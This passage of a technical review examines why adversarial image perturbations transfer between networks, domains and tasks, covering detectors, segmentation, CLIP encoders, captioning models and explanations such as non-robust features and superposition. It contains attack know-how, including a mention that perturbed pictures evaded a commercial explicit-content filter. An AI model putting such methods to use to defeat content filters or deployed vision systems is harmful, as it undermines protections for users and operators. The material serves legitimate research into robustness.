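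The effect was larger where pretraining had improved the networks' accuracy more. This may be because the two networks depend on the same ImageNet features, or because more accurate networks are more alike. The surrogate and victim worked on the same kind of medical image, so the size of the effect may be different for attacks between domains. Training the two networks on different images considerably weakened the attacks, especially when their architectures also differed.

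The other study, *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (Huan, Wang and colleagues, 2020), suggests a smaller effect. The researchers fine-tuned four ImageNet architectures on CIFAR-10, on Caltech-101 (photographs of 101 kinds of object) and on a private set of insurance documents. They then attacked each victim with perturbations made from the final scores of each of the four original ImageNet networks, with a budget of 10. The mean fooling rate was 25.91% when the perturbation came from the network the victim started from, and 15.04% when it came from another ImageNet network.

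Even these low rates may overstate the effect. They are described as the share of labels that changed, but under the one-step attack they stay within about 2.5 points of each victim's clean error, which suggests that they are total error rates. The victims' clean error averaged 11.6%, so the attack would have added about 14 points when surrogate and victim shared their starting weights and 3 points when they shared only the pretraining dataset. However, the attack is weak. Its loss becomes very large when a single altered score gets close to zero, so the attack may disturb the other features very little. A stronger attack could benefit more from shared pretraining.

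Neyshabur and colleagues found that X-ray networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights had much more similar first layers than those trained separately, so ChexNet probably inherited some early features. Yet a shared architecture and possibly shared starting weights seem to have helped little, since DenseNet-121 was the hardest victim to fool for Naseer and colleagues and only slightly easier than average for Nakka and Salzmann. Inherited features could still have helped against all the victims, because they had all learned from ImageNet.

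If the Places victims started from ImageNet weights, Fast Feature Fool transferred to networks fine-tuned from ImageNet models, perhaps from the surrogate itself, and its small loss of strength is less surprising. If they started from random weights, the results are much better evidence that separately trained networks share features.

Shared weights can't explain all cross-domain transfer, because the attack in *CDTA* worked well on most victims trained from random weights, although with a larger budget. The bird, car and aircraft scores in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* are the most likely to be inflated, but nobody has measured by how much. Measuring this would require retraining those victims from random weights and attacking them with the same generators. The retrained classifiers would probably be less accurate, as happened with the pet classifiers trained from random weights in the 2021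 study. A fair comparison would therefore need enough extra training images to bring both versions to a similar clean accuracy.

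## Attacks on other tasks and attacks that aim at a chosen output

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names the object. Engineers commonly build detectors on a network pretrained to classify ImageNet images, as Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) note in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*. A perturbation made for a classifier may therefore disturb features that the detector also uses, even though the two networks produce different kinds of output.

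### From classifiers to object detectors

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by half its width has an overlap of only one third, so it counts as wrong at that threshold.

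Suppose the test pictures contain four dogs, and the detector's dog boxes, from most to least confident, are correct, correct, wrong and correct. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, so it is 1 at the first and second dogs and 3/4 at the third. The detector never finds the fourth dog, which counts as 0. The average precision for dogs is the mean of these four values, 0.69, or 69 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes. A low value can come from missed objects, wrong labels, misplaced boxes or false alarms.

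Nakka and Salzmann attacked four SSD object detectors trained on PASCAL VOC. They trained each perturbation generator against an ImageNet classifier and used a perturbation budget of 16, compared with 10 in most of their other tests. The detectors averaged 62.68 mAP on clean images.

| Practice images | Final scores, cross-entropy | Final scores, relativistic loss | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
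| Comics | 22.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 |
| Paintings | 21.2 | 19.8 | 10.5 |
| ImageNet | 14.5 | 14.4 | 9.3 |

*Mean mAP after attack over five surrogates and four detectors; lower means a stronger attack.*

The attack on a middle layer was the strongest, and it worked almost as well with comics as with ImageNet photographs. The older attacks on the classifier's final scores also removed about two thirds of the detectors' mAP. The middle-layer attack also worked across architectures. The comics generator trained against VGG-16 left a VGG-16 detector with 3.60 mAP and a MobileNet detector with 4.30. The experiment had no noise control, so it is unclear how much of the damage any disturbance of this size would have caused.

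### Pushing features away from their clean values

The 2018 attack by Naseer and colleagues optimises each picture separately. It increases the distance between the features of the clean and altered pictures at conv3-3 in VGG-16, the layer just before the third pooling layer. Nakka and Salzmann later used a similar loss. Naseer and colleagues call the distance perceptual because distances between VGG features agree well with human judgements of how different two pictures look. The search starts by adding random noise, because at the clean picture the distance is zero and gives the attack no direction.

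They chose this objective after examining an ordinary many-step attack on Inception-v3's labels. With more steps, the attack disturbed the features less and transferred less well to Inception-v4. It had apparently found precise changes that crossed Inception-v3's decision boundary without moving its features far. This may also be why the ten-step attack in the review by Wang and colleagues transferred less well than the one-step attack.

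| Victim | Measure | Clean | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, an object detector | mAP | 53.78 | 22.75 | 5.16 |
| SegNet-Basic, which labels every pixel | Share of pixels correct | 79.70% | 52.48% | 32.59% |

*Results on everyday photographs for RetinaNet and on driving scenes for SegNet-Basic.*

Strongly smoothing the images lowered RetinaNet's clean score to 42.79 but raised its score under the attack with a budget of 8 from 22.75 to 32.21. The attack therefore seems to depend partly on fine detail at this budget. At a budget of 16, smoothing raised the score only from 5.16 to 9.56.

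### Making a feature map uniform

Dispersion reduction takes a different approach. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, compare it to lowering a picture's contrast until the objects are hard to make out. The attack changes the pixels to minimise the standard deviation of one layer's activations,

g = √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² ÷ (n − 1) ),

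where a₁ to aₙ are the activations and ā is their mean. The loss uses neither a label nor the clean features.

To explain why this harms other tasks, they consider an output y that is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w. A small step of size α that reduces g changes y by approximately

Δy = −α Cov(w, a) ÷ g.

If y is high because the activations match the pattern in w, the covariance is positive and y falls. The output could stand for a dog, a letter of text or the presence of any object.

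However, a lower score doesn't always cause an error. Suppose a layer has two activations, 6 and 2, and the network computes the "dog" score as the first minus the second and the "cat" score as the second minus the first. The scores are 4 and −4. Halving the spread changes the activations to 5 and 3, and the scores to 2 and −2. A classifier would still output "dog", but a detector that reports only objects scoring above 3 would miss the dog. In the examples from Lu and colleagues, objects disappear from the output.

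This could partly explain why dispersion reduction was so weak against the bird, car and aircraft classifiers in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, although the budget there was also smaller. In practice the attack doesn't shrink activations evenly, so it can change a classifier's ranking too.

Lu and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers to attack five detectors and two segmentation networks, with a budget of 16. On two standard photograph collections, the detectors averaged 12.8 mAP under attack. The segmentation networks averaged 20.0 on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. The paper gives no scores on clean pictures for these tests. But on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, the researchers scored each network against its own predictions for the clean pictures, so an attack with no effect would score 100.

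| Attack | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion reduction | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Labels, with random image transformations | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Labels, plain many-step attack | 13.3 | 22.6 |

*Average agreement with clean predictions, calculated from Lu and colleagues, with the same step size and 100 steps for every attack.*

The published gaps between dispersion reduction and its best rival are about twice as large as the gaps under equal settings, because the rivals' averages include a weaker setting with 20 small steps. Under equal settings, even a plain attack on ImageNet labels ruined most of the detectors' output. Like the results from Nakka and Salzmann, this shows that an attack can damage another task without targeting features directly.

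An earlier version, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), compared the attack at three depths of each surrogate.

| Surrogate and layer | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, conv1-2 | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| VGG-16, conv3-3 | 18.3 | 33.8 |
| VGG-16, conv5-1 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, first convolution | 28.3 | 57.3 |
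| ResNet-152, middle | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-152, late | 20.5 | 38.5 |

*Detector mAP after attack; lower means a stronger attack.*

Jia and colleagues conclude that middle layers are the best targets. That holds for VGG-16, but in ResNet-152 the late layer was best against both detectors. The earliest layer was never the best target, which is evidence against the simplest form of the early-layer explanation for detectors as well as classifiers.

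The attack also affected commercial services. Lu and colleagues used VGG-16 as the surrogate and sent 100 perturbed pictures to each of four Google Cloud Vision services. Google's filter still flagged 35% of the explicit pictures, and its text reader recognised 4.1% of the words. Any failure to detect the content is enough for someone trying to get a picture past a filter.

### Why choosing the error is harder

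Feature-level attacks of this kind shift the features by a large amount but don't aim the shift at a particular output of the victim. The victim's later layers learned from features of clean images, so a large shift is likely to disrupt some output.

An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong label scores higher than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen label scores higher than every other label, of which there are 364 if the victim model has 365 labels. If an untargeted attack caused errors on 90% of pictures and spread them evenly over the wrong labels, it would produce any given wrong label on only about 0.25% of pictures. Real errors often cluster on a few labels, but the attacker doesn't choose which ones.

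### Aiming at a label the surrogate doesn't have

In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues target a label that the surrogate was not trained on. They first run clean images from each of the surrogate's classes through the victim and count how often it predicts each label. If the victim often classifies lizards as snakes, "lizard" becomes the proxy for "snake". The attacker then perturbs any image so that the surrogate classifies it as a lizard, in the hope that the victim will classify it as a snake.

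This requires the victim's predicted labels but not its probabilities or weights, which is still more information than a strict transfer attack allows. The attacker does the matching once, before making any perturbations. For the largest experiment, the researchers ran all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set through a network trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. However, the matches were similar for victims with different architectures, so an attacker could build the table of matches using another network trained on the same data, or guess obvious pairs.

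They compared two ways of using the proxy. One raises the surrogate's final score for the proxy class. The other, the feature distribution attack, trains small extra classifiers that estimate from a layer's features whether a picture belongs to the proxy class. It then maximises the average over several layers l of

p(proxy | f_l(x + δ)) + η ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖ ÷ ‖f_l(x)‖.

The first term moves the features towards the proxy class, the second moves them away from their clean values, and η sets the balance between the two terms. The budget was 16, and the victim models had classified every clean image correctly.

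| Surrogate and victim classes | Pairs tested | Final scores: any error / chosen label | Features: any error / chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ImageNet groups with similar themes | 11 | 27.1% / 7.3% | 63.5% / 32.5% |
| Separate ImageNet groups with fewer shared themes | 10 | 27.1% / 5.2% | 54.5% / 21.1% |
| ImageNet to Places365, class in both | 8 | 58.2% / 3.1% | 88.8% / 43.7% |
| ImageNet to Places365, class only in Places365 | 12 | 57.6% / 2.3% | 83.7% / 26.4% |

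*Averages calculated from the published results for each pair of classes.*

Attacking features gave much better control than attacking final scores, but these averages overstate how well the method works in general because Inkawhich and colleagues tested only pairs with strong matches. Even a strong match did not guarantee control. With "boat" as the proxy for "large vehicle", the feature attack caused errors on 59.9% of pictures but produced "large vehicle" on only 2.1%, less than the 4.3% expected if the errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels.

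Success also depended on the original picture. Using "lizard" to produce "snake" worked on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. Further queries to the victim model raised the success rate more. In one test that used "monkey" to produce "mustelids" (the weasel family), the success rate rose from 24% with no queries during the attack to 81% after 1,000.

### Encoders that serve many tasks

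Engineers increasingly use one pretrained image encoder for classification, segmentation, depth estimation and retrieval, as Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. An attack on the encoder's features can then affect all these tasks. CLIP, the best-known family of such encoders, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. It is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so it can classify a picture by finding the label text with the closest vector.

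Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, built one fixed pattern from up to 64 surrogate CLIP-type encoders and tested it on nine others, with a perturbation budget of 12. The pattern lowers the similarity between an encoder's vectors for the clean and perturbed images. At each step, the method favours the surrogates that the pattern has fooled least. Untargeted success, measured as the share of the clean score that the attack removes, averaged 75.6% over eight classification datasets, compared with 48.4% for a pattern built from a single surrogate.

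The same pattern lowered the caption scores of four large vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model, by 25% to 64%. None of these models used any of the surrogates as its image encoder.

Patterns made from ImageNet classifiers also transferred to the nine CLIP encoders, removing 38% to 51% of the clean score on average. The improved version of Fast Feature Fool removed 40.7% with a classifier as the surrogate and 34.6% with a segmentation network. Shared weights are an unlikely cause, since CLIP encoders learn from captioned web images. The averages depend heavily on tiny images. The pattern made from the classifier removed 72.4% of the score on CIFAR-100 but only 24.3% on ImageNet. The study also has no noise control.

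Transfer between encoders can also depend on the direction of the attack. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 62% and 70% on two retrieval tasks for attacks from ALBEF, another image-text model, to CLIP, but 32% and 50% in the opposite direction. Older methods did far worse from CLIP to ALBEF, degrading the top retrieval result by less than 8% in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025). Shared features alone can't explain the asymmetry, because they are the same whichever model is attacked. One victim may be more fragile, or one surrogate may give the attacker more useful gradients.

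X-Transfer can also aim at a chosen text. The researchers added the text to each victim's list of labels and counted a success when the perturbed picture matched that text most closely. The average success rate was 80.4%. This is higher than the untargeted rate, but the two are not comparable, because a picture can be closest to the added text while the correct label still ranks above all the original wrong ones, which counts as a success only for the targeted attack.

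The attacker had less control over the output when the victim model wrote captions. The targeted patterns lowered the caption score by 35% to 71%, but the resulting captions scored only 11 to 18 out of 100 for matching the chosen text. The matching score counts shared runs of up to four words, so it may understate the attacker's control when a caption conveys the target in other words.

*Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) checks whether the chosen object appears anywhere in the caption. When pictures included a logo designed to fool a classifier, the object appeared in 30% of captions for ordinary photographs and 41% for infrared ones. The logo is visible, so these rates don't apply to perturbations limited to a small size.

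One reason for the loss of control may be that the language model relies on different parts of the picture than the encoder does. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found such differences between an encoder and the full model built on it, and between two encoders given the same picture.

### What control of the output implies about shared features

In the 20 ImageNet-to-Places365 pairs, the feature attack's error rate was between 76% and 95%, while its success at producing the chosen label ranged from 7% to 81%. The choice of proxy class therefore had little effect on how often the victim model misclassified images, but a large effect on how often it predicted the chosen label. Most of the errors seem to come from a disturbance that isn't specific to any class. Shared edges and textures could explain that, but so could a general sensitivity to perturbations of this size.

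To produce a chosen label, the perturbation must also change features that the victim network uses to predict that label. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that lizards and snakes share a scaly texture, and that beetles and spiders share thin, jointed legs. An edge detector responds to all four animals, so features at that level can't by themselves distinguish a snake from a spider. The successful targeted attacks are therefore evidence that networks with different labels also share some more complex features. This agrees with the 2014 definition, under which a feature can be general for one pair of tasks and specific for another.

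The patterns from X-Transfer also contain more than edges. Many resemble buildings mixed with nonsense text, and those made from encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures resemble those pictures. If a perturbation exploited only features common to all image networks, it should depend less on the surrogate's training data.

Failed targeted attacks are weaker evidence. Even if two networks had identical early layers, the attacker would not know how the victim's later layers turn the features they share into labels, so a targeted attack could fail while an untargeted one succeeded.

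## Other explanations of the same transfer

Two networks can fail on the same perturbation for reasons largely unrelated to their first layers. For example, they may have learned the same unreliable cues from their training images or have similar architectures. Most evidence for these explanations comes from pairs of networks trained on the same dataset, so it is often unclear whether the explanations also apply to attacks across domains.

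### Predictive patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks can exploit patterns that really do help to predict the label. They call any function f of the image a feature, whichever layer computes it. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if

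average over x of [the smallest value of y · f(x + δ) within the budget] ≥ γ

for some positive γ. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. A faint pixel pattern found in most cat photographs and few dog photographs would be an example, since it helps a classifier but an attacker can add or erase it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn such features along with robust ones. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones, and an attack on those features will then work on both.

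To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a classifier assigned it to the next class in a fixed order, and then gave the image that wrong label. To a person, every image in the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly labelled 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10%. When they chose the wrong classes at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the labels of clean images.

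Some of those patterns may be robust. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that faint robust cues in the perturbations could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy in one random-label experiment.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the fixed-order set, which was built by attacking a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained classifier of that architecture. They take this as evidence that transfer comes from shared non-robust features. With only five architectures, similarity of design could also explain the pattern. A network built like ResNet-50 might both learn more from its perturbations and be fooled by them more often.

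Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tested the same link by designing perturbations that don't transfer. The attack targets one ResNet-18, f, and uses ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images from different random weights. It minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where L is the classification error, t the chosen wrong label and y the correct one. The first term makes f choose the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten networks correct.

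| Attack, budget 8 | Success on f | Success on a new ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy of a network trained on the perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ten-step attack | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Attack that spares the other ten networks | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

*Success means producing the chosen wrong label. Results from Nakkiran.*

The new ResNet-18 in the third column was not one of the ten. A fresh network trained on the perturbations that failed to transfer to this ResNet-18 also learned almost nothing about the correct labels. In a published reply, Ilyas and colleagues say this result strengthens the connection between transfer and useful features.

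All these networks had the same architecture and training images, so their early features should have been about as similar as those of separately trained networks can be. An attack with a perturbation of normal size still fooled one of them almost every time and the others almost never. Similar early features therefore do not guarantee that an attack will transfer.

The share of perturbations that rely on data features depends on the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested each successful attack on four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random seed. They classed an attack as a bug, meaning a blind spot of one particular network, if it hardly changed the four networks' average output. On CIFAR-10 and the house-number digits of SVHN, a sizeable share of attacks at small budgets were bugs,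 while most attacks at larger budgets changed data features.

Crawford and colleagues also transformed the attacked images with the flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Images altered by ordinary attacks at a budget of 16 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images altered by attacks designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually returned to the correct label. An attacker might therefore be able to discard the least transferable perturbations without access to the victim network.

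### Whether the patterns cross domains

A feature's usefulness depends on both the images and their labels. A texture that separates two dog breeds may never appear in a picture of a house number, or it may appear but not help identify the digit. Ilyas and colleagues make their argument for classifiers trained on independent samples of the same data, and neither their experiments nor Nakkiran's test any other case.

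The argument could extend to related collections of photographs. Bird, car and aircraft classifiers may well use some of the same brittle textures as an ImageNet network, especially if they started from ImageNet weights. For it to explain transfer from an X-ray surrogate to a photograph classifier, the same features would have to help both detect pneumonia and distinguish, say, dog breeds. That is possible, since an untargeted attack only needs the victim to use the feature, which can be associated with unrelated labels in the two networks.

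The early-layer account predicts that transfer depends on similar early filters, whatever cues the two datasets share, while the non-robust account predicts that it depends on shared predictive cues, at whatever depth the networks compute them. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, training the surrogate on the same subject as the victim barely increased the damage from its attacks. However, their measure of whether the two networks' outputs moved in matching directions rose from 0.146 to 0.357, as expected if shared cues affect which error the victim makes.

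A direct test would repeat the mislabelling experiment across domains. Researchers would use an X-ray surrogate to perturb dog photographs, label each photograph with the wrong class that a dog classifier assigns to it, and train a new network on these mislabelled photographs. If that network classified clean dog photographs better than chance, after allowing for leaked robust cues, the X-ray model's perturbations would contain features useful for classifying dogs.

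### Features that share directions

Non-robust features explain which patterns an attack uses but not why a small change has such a large effect inside the network. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then can't all have perpendicular directions, so changing one also changes the apparent strength of others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network reads feature j as

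aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every i other than j.

Interference is the sum of the other features' contributions to one feature's reading. Suppose three features are represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. Raising the second feature by 0.2 then lowers the reading of the first by 0.1, although the first hasn't changed. Ordinary images activate few features at once, which keeps interference small, but an attacker can change many features so that their effects on one reading add up.

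Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether such interference can explain transfer. They trained small linear networks to identify which group of input numbers had the largest total. Each network had a layer with fewer dimensions than there were groups, and the information had to pass through it. They also varied how often inputs from different groups were active together.

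| Relation between groups in the training data | Attacks that transferred between random seeds |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Groups active in pairs | 33% |
| All groups linked in a fixed circular order | 98% |

When the data had no such structure, each network arranged its features differently, and attacks on one rarely worked on another. With the circular order, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, up to a rotation. A rotation doesn't protect the second network, for much the same reason that Gupta and colleagues gave for mixed features. When the middle layer had a dimension for every group, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

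To test real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, overlap between the class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other eight classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. These tests examined the structure of attacks, not transfer, so the evidence on transfer comes from the synthetic networks.

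If superposition explains transfer, then transfer should depend on which features occur together in each network's training data. X-rays and photographs presumably have very different statistics for objects but more similar ones for edges, so the two networks could share interference between features in early layers even if they don't share it near the output. Superposition could then be the mechanism by which early layers cause transfer, rather than a competing explanation.

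Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, measured interference layer by layer but didn't test transfer. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and counted the active features in an ImageNet ResNet-18.

| Layer | Clean images | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
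|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| First stage | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Last stage | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

*Average number of active features, from Gorton and Lewis.*

The one-step attack raised the count by nearly 30% in the first convolution and the first stage, but by less than 2% in the last stage. The many-step attack raised it about as much in the first stage and nearly tripled it in the last. When Wang and colleagues compared attacks from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the one-step attack transferred better. That would fit the early-layer account, but the counts and the transfer result come from different networks, and the many-step attack disturbed the first stage about as much.

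### Architecture and input handling

Attacks can transfer between networks with similar architectures, regardless of what the networks learned. The cross-domain tests in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* show this for the middle-layer attack of Zhang and colleagues. The CIFAR victim networks resemble VGG networks, and attacks made with the VGG-19 surrogate were clearly the best at fooling them.

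| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 39.04% | 68.25% | 6.38% | 9.84% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.24% | 49.36% | 3.75% | 7.35% |
| DenseNet-169 | 22.05% | 45.82% | 12.79% | 10.75% |

*Share of altered images that fooled the victim, at a budget of 10.*

All three surrogates were trained on ImageNet, so the training data can't explain why they rank differently on CIFAR and on the digits. If shared early features were the main cause of transfer, changing only the architecture should matter less than changing the domain. But among the car classifiers that Zhang and colleagues attacked, changing only the victim's architecture changed its accuracy after attack by about 40 points. The early-layer explanation could still fit this result if different architectures learn different early features from the same pictures, or amplify them differently.

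A similar design does not guarantee transfer either. The X-ray surrogate ChexNet is a DenseNet-121, yet Naseer and colleagues found the DenseNet-121 photograph classifier the hardest victim to fool. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared the layers of several convolutional networks. Overall similarity was fairly constant across architectures, though scores were lower and more variable in the intermediate and specialised layers. Success rates, however, varied widely between networks and attack methods, so overall similarity alone is unlikely to explain much of that variation.

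Differences in how networks rescale pixels can look like differences between domains. An ImageNet network typically divides pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225, while the CIFAR and digit victims divide by 0.5. A change of 10 out of 255 therefore becomes 0.174 in the ImageNet network and 0.078 in the victims. A victim isn't necessarily safer as a result, because it can compensate by learning larger weights in its first layer. But a generator trained with the ImageNet scaling was trained on a different contrast from the one the victim receives. Random normalisation was meant to correct this mismatch.

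The same issue can affect the reported perturbation budget. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, note that one software library rescales MobileNet's input pixels to between −1 and 1 in a step outside the model. A perturbation of 1 applied after that step equals about 128 on the usual 0–255 scale. They added the rescaling step to every model that lacked one, so that a given budget allowed the same pixel change in each.

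Resolution is harder to correct for, because a pattern designed for a 224-pixel photograph must be shrunk or heavily cropped to fit a 32-pixel CIFAR or SVHN image. Enlarging the small images and training new victim networks on them would separate the effect of image size from the effect of subject matter, although the enlarged images would still lack fine detail.

### A surrogate that reads the picture in patches

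Using a surrogate with a completely different architecture is a stronger test of the early-layer account. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* presents an attack called dSVA that uses two vision transformers, DINO and MAE, trained on ImageNet without labels. Neither begins with the stack of small filters found in a convolutional network.

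In each layer of a transformer, every image patch has a query vector and a key vector. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. dSVA trains a generator to lower the cosine similarity between the keys of clean and altered images in DINO, and between their queries in MAE. An optional weighting emphasises the patches that receive the most attention.

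Transfer to other ImageNet networks tended to improve with layer depth, the opposite of what the early-layer account would predict, but fell at the last layer. The attack therefore targets the second-to-last layer. At a perturbation budget of 10, the combined attack fooled VGG-16 on 96.78% of images and ResNet-50 on 81.70%, so perturbations produced from deep transformer features can disturb convolutional networks.

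Across domains, its advantage depended on the victim.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10 | ResNet-50 victims | Other bird, car and aircraft victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, middle layer | 39.04% | 68.25% | 6.38% | 9.84% | 71.92% | 43.16% |
| DenseNet-169, middle layer | 22.05% | 45.82% | 12.79% | 10.75% | 90.40% | 56.81% |
| DINO and MAE together | 23.64% | 50.28% | 8.94% | 11.04% | 64.36% | 73.09% |

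*Share of altered images that fooled the victim. The last two columns are averages over three and six classifiers, calculated from the published results. The transformers used 16-pixel steps between patches and no attention weighting.*

Over all nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers, dSVA averaged 70.2% and the DenseNet-169 attack 68.0%. The two attacks were about equally strong overall, but the DenseNet-169 attack was much better against ResNet-50, and dSVA was better against the other two designs. The paper also reports that dSVA beats the older attacks on digits, but the best version of dSVA, which used DINO alone, led the DenseNet-169 attack by only 0.09 points.

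These results weaken the claim that attacks need matching convolutional filters to transfer, but they don't rule out shared early features. A transformer's first step applies the same weights to every patch, which is a convolution with large steps, so it could still learn to detect edges. The surrogates were also trained on ImageNet, as were the bird, car and aircraft victim models before fine-tuning.

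How the transformer was trained also mattered. When the surrogate was a transformer trained with labels, the middle-layer attack of Zhang and colleagues, which compares features, fooled ResNet-50 on only 21.83% of images. The older attack, which uses the surrogate's final scores, fooled it on 74.32%.

### Texture and fine detail

The surrogate may matter mainly because it leads the generator to a strong artificial texture. If convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, covering a picture with a misleading texture could fool many of them, whatever filters the surrogate had learned. A synthetic pattern of stripes or dots should then work without any surrogate, whereas under the early-layer account the attack needs the surrogate's features.

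The cross-domain studies discussed so far use random noise, which has no repeated texture, as their surrogate-free control. Simple synthetic textures with the same perturbation budget would be a stricter control. A surrogate's attack would be evidence of shared learned features only to the extent that it outperforms the best of these textures.

There is some indirect evidence that texture plays a role. The generators examined in *NAT* had learned to add similar circular textures to every picture, and in an earlier experiment by Naseer and colleagues, smoothing the images recovered part of a detector's score.

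dSVA uses two transformers: MAE, which tends to capture local texture, and DINO, which tends to capture overall shape. The MAE attack fooled ResNet-50 on 78.07% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 57.59% for the DINO attack. The DINO attack did better against all eight ImageNet networks with defences against adversarial attacks, with an average success rate of 19.1% to MAE's 13.8% at a budget of 16. Attacking texture may therefore work better against ordinary networks, and attacking shape against defended ones.

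The cross-domain results are less clear. The dSVA paper attributes DINO's success on house numbers to its sensitivity to shape. But that success depended on the step between patches. With 16-pixel steps, DINO fooled the digit classifier on 12.88% of images and MAE on 6.80%. With 8-pixel steps, DINO's rate fell to 6.54% and MAE's rose to 9.13%. The labels "texture" and "shape" also describe what the surrogates tend to learn, which doesn't establish which property of the perturbation fooled the victim. That could be tested by filtering fine or coarse detail out of the perturbation and measuring how well the attack still worked.

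### Robust networks as surrogates

Adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate. Awad and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same ImageNet architectures. They attacked 2,000 pictures with a perturbation budget of 16, averaging gradients over darker versions of each picture.

| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
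| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

*Average accuracy after attack over four surrogates and eight victims per cell; lower means a stronger attack.*

The fair comparison is within each column, where the victims are the same. Using a robust surrogate lowered the accuracy of ordinary victims by about 6 points and that of robust victims by about 35. The attack was far stronger than anything in the robust victims' training, which had prepared them for perturbations of only 2.

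Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training makes networks depend on meaningful parts of objects, which other networks use too. In their examples, the pixels that mattered most to a robust network lay on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary network relied more on feather texture and background. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also found that robust classifiers are better surrogates for targeted and untargeted attacks. It proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the larger ones that people recognise, so an attack on a robust network would disturb both.

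Both kinds of surrogate used the same architectures and images, so the simplest early-layer account does not explain such a large difference. It could explain the difference if adversarial training also changes the first layers. Attacking only those layers in both kinds of network would test this.

The result also fits poorly with superposition as an explanation of transfer. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in robust networks, yet attacks generated on robust networks transferred better. Perhaps those attacks change useful features directly and rely less on interference. These comparisons all used victims trained on ImageNet, so they don't show whether a robust surrogate would also work better against a bird or digit classifier.

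### Alignment in the first training steps

Networks can start to share vulnerable directions before they have learned to classify anything. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained two networks from different random weights to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and after each training step measured the angle between the perturbations that would most effectively fool each network on the same picture. At first the angle was close to 90°, as expected for random directions in 3,072 dimensions. After a single step it was below 40°, although both networks still had 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

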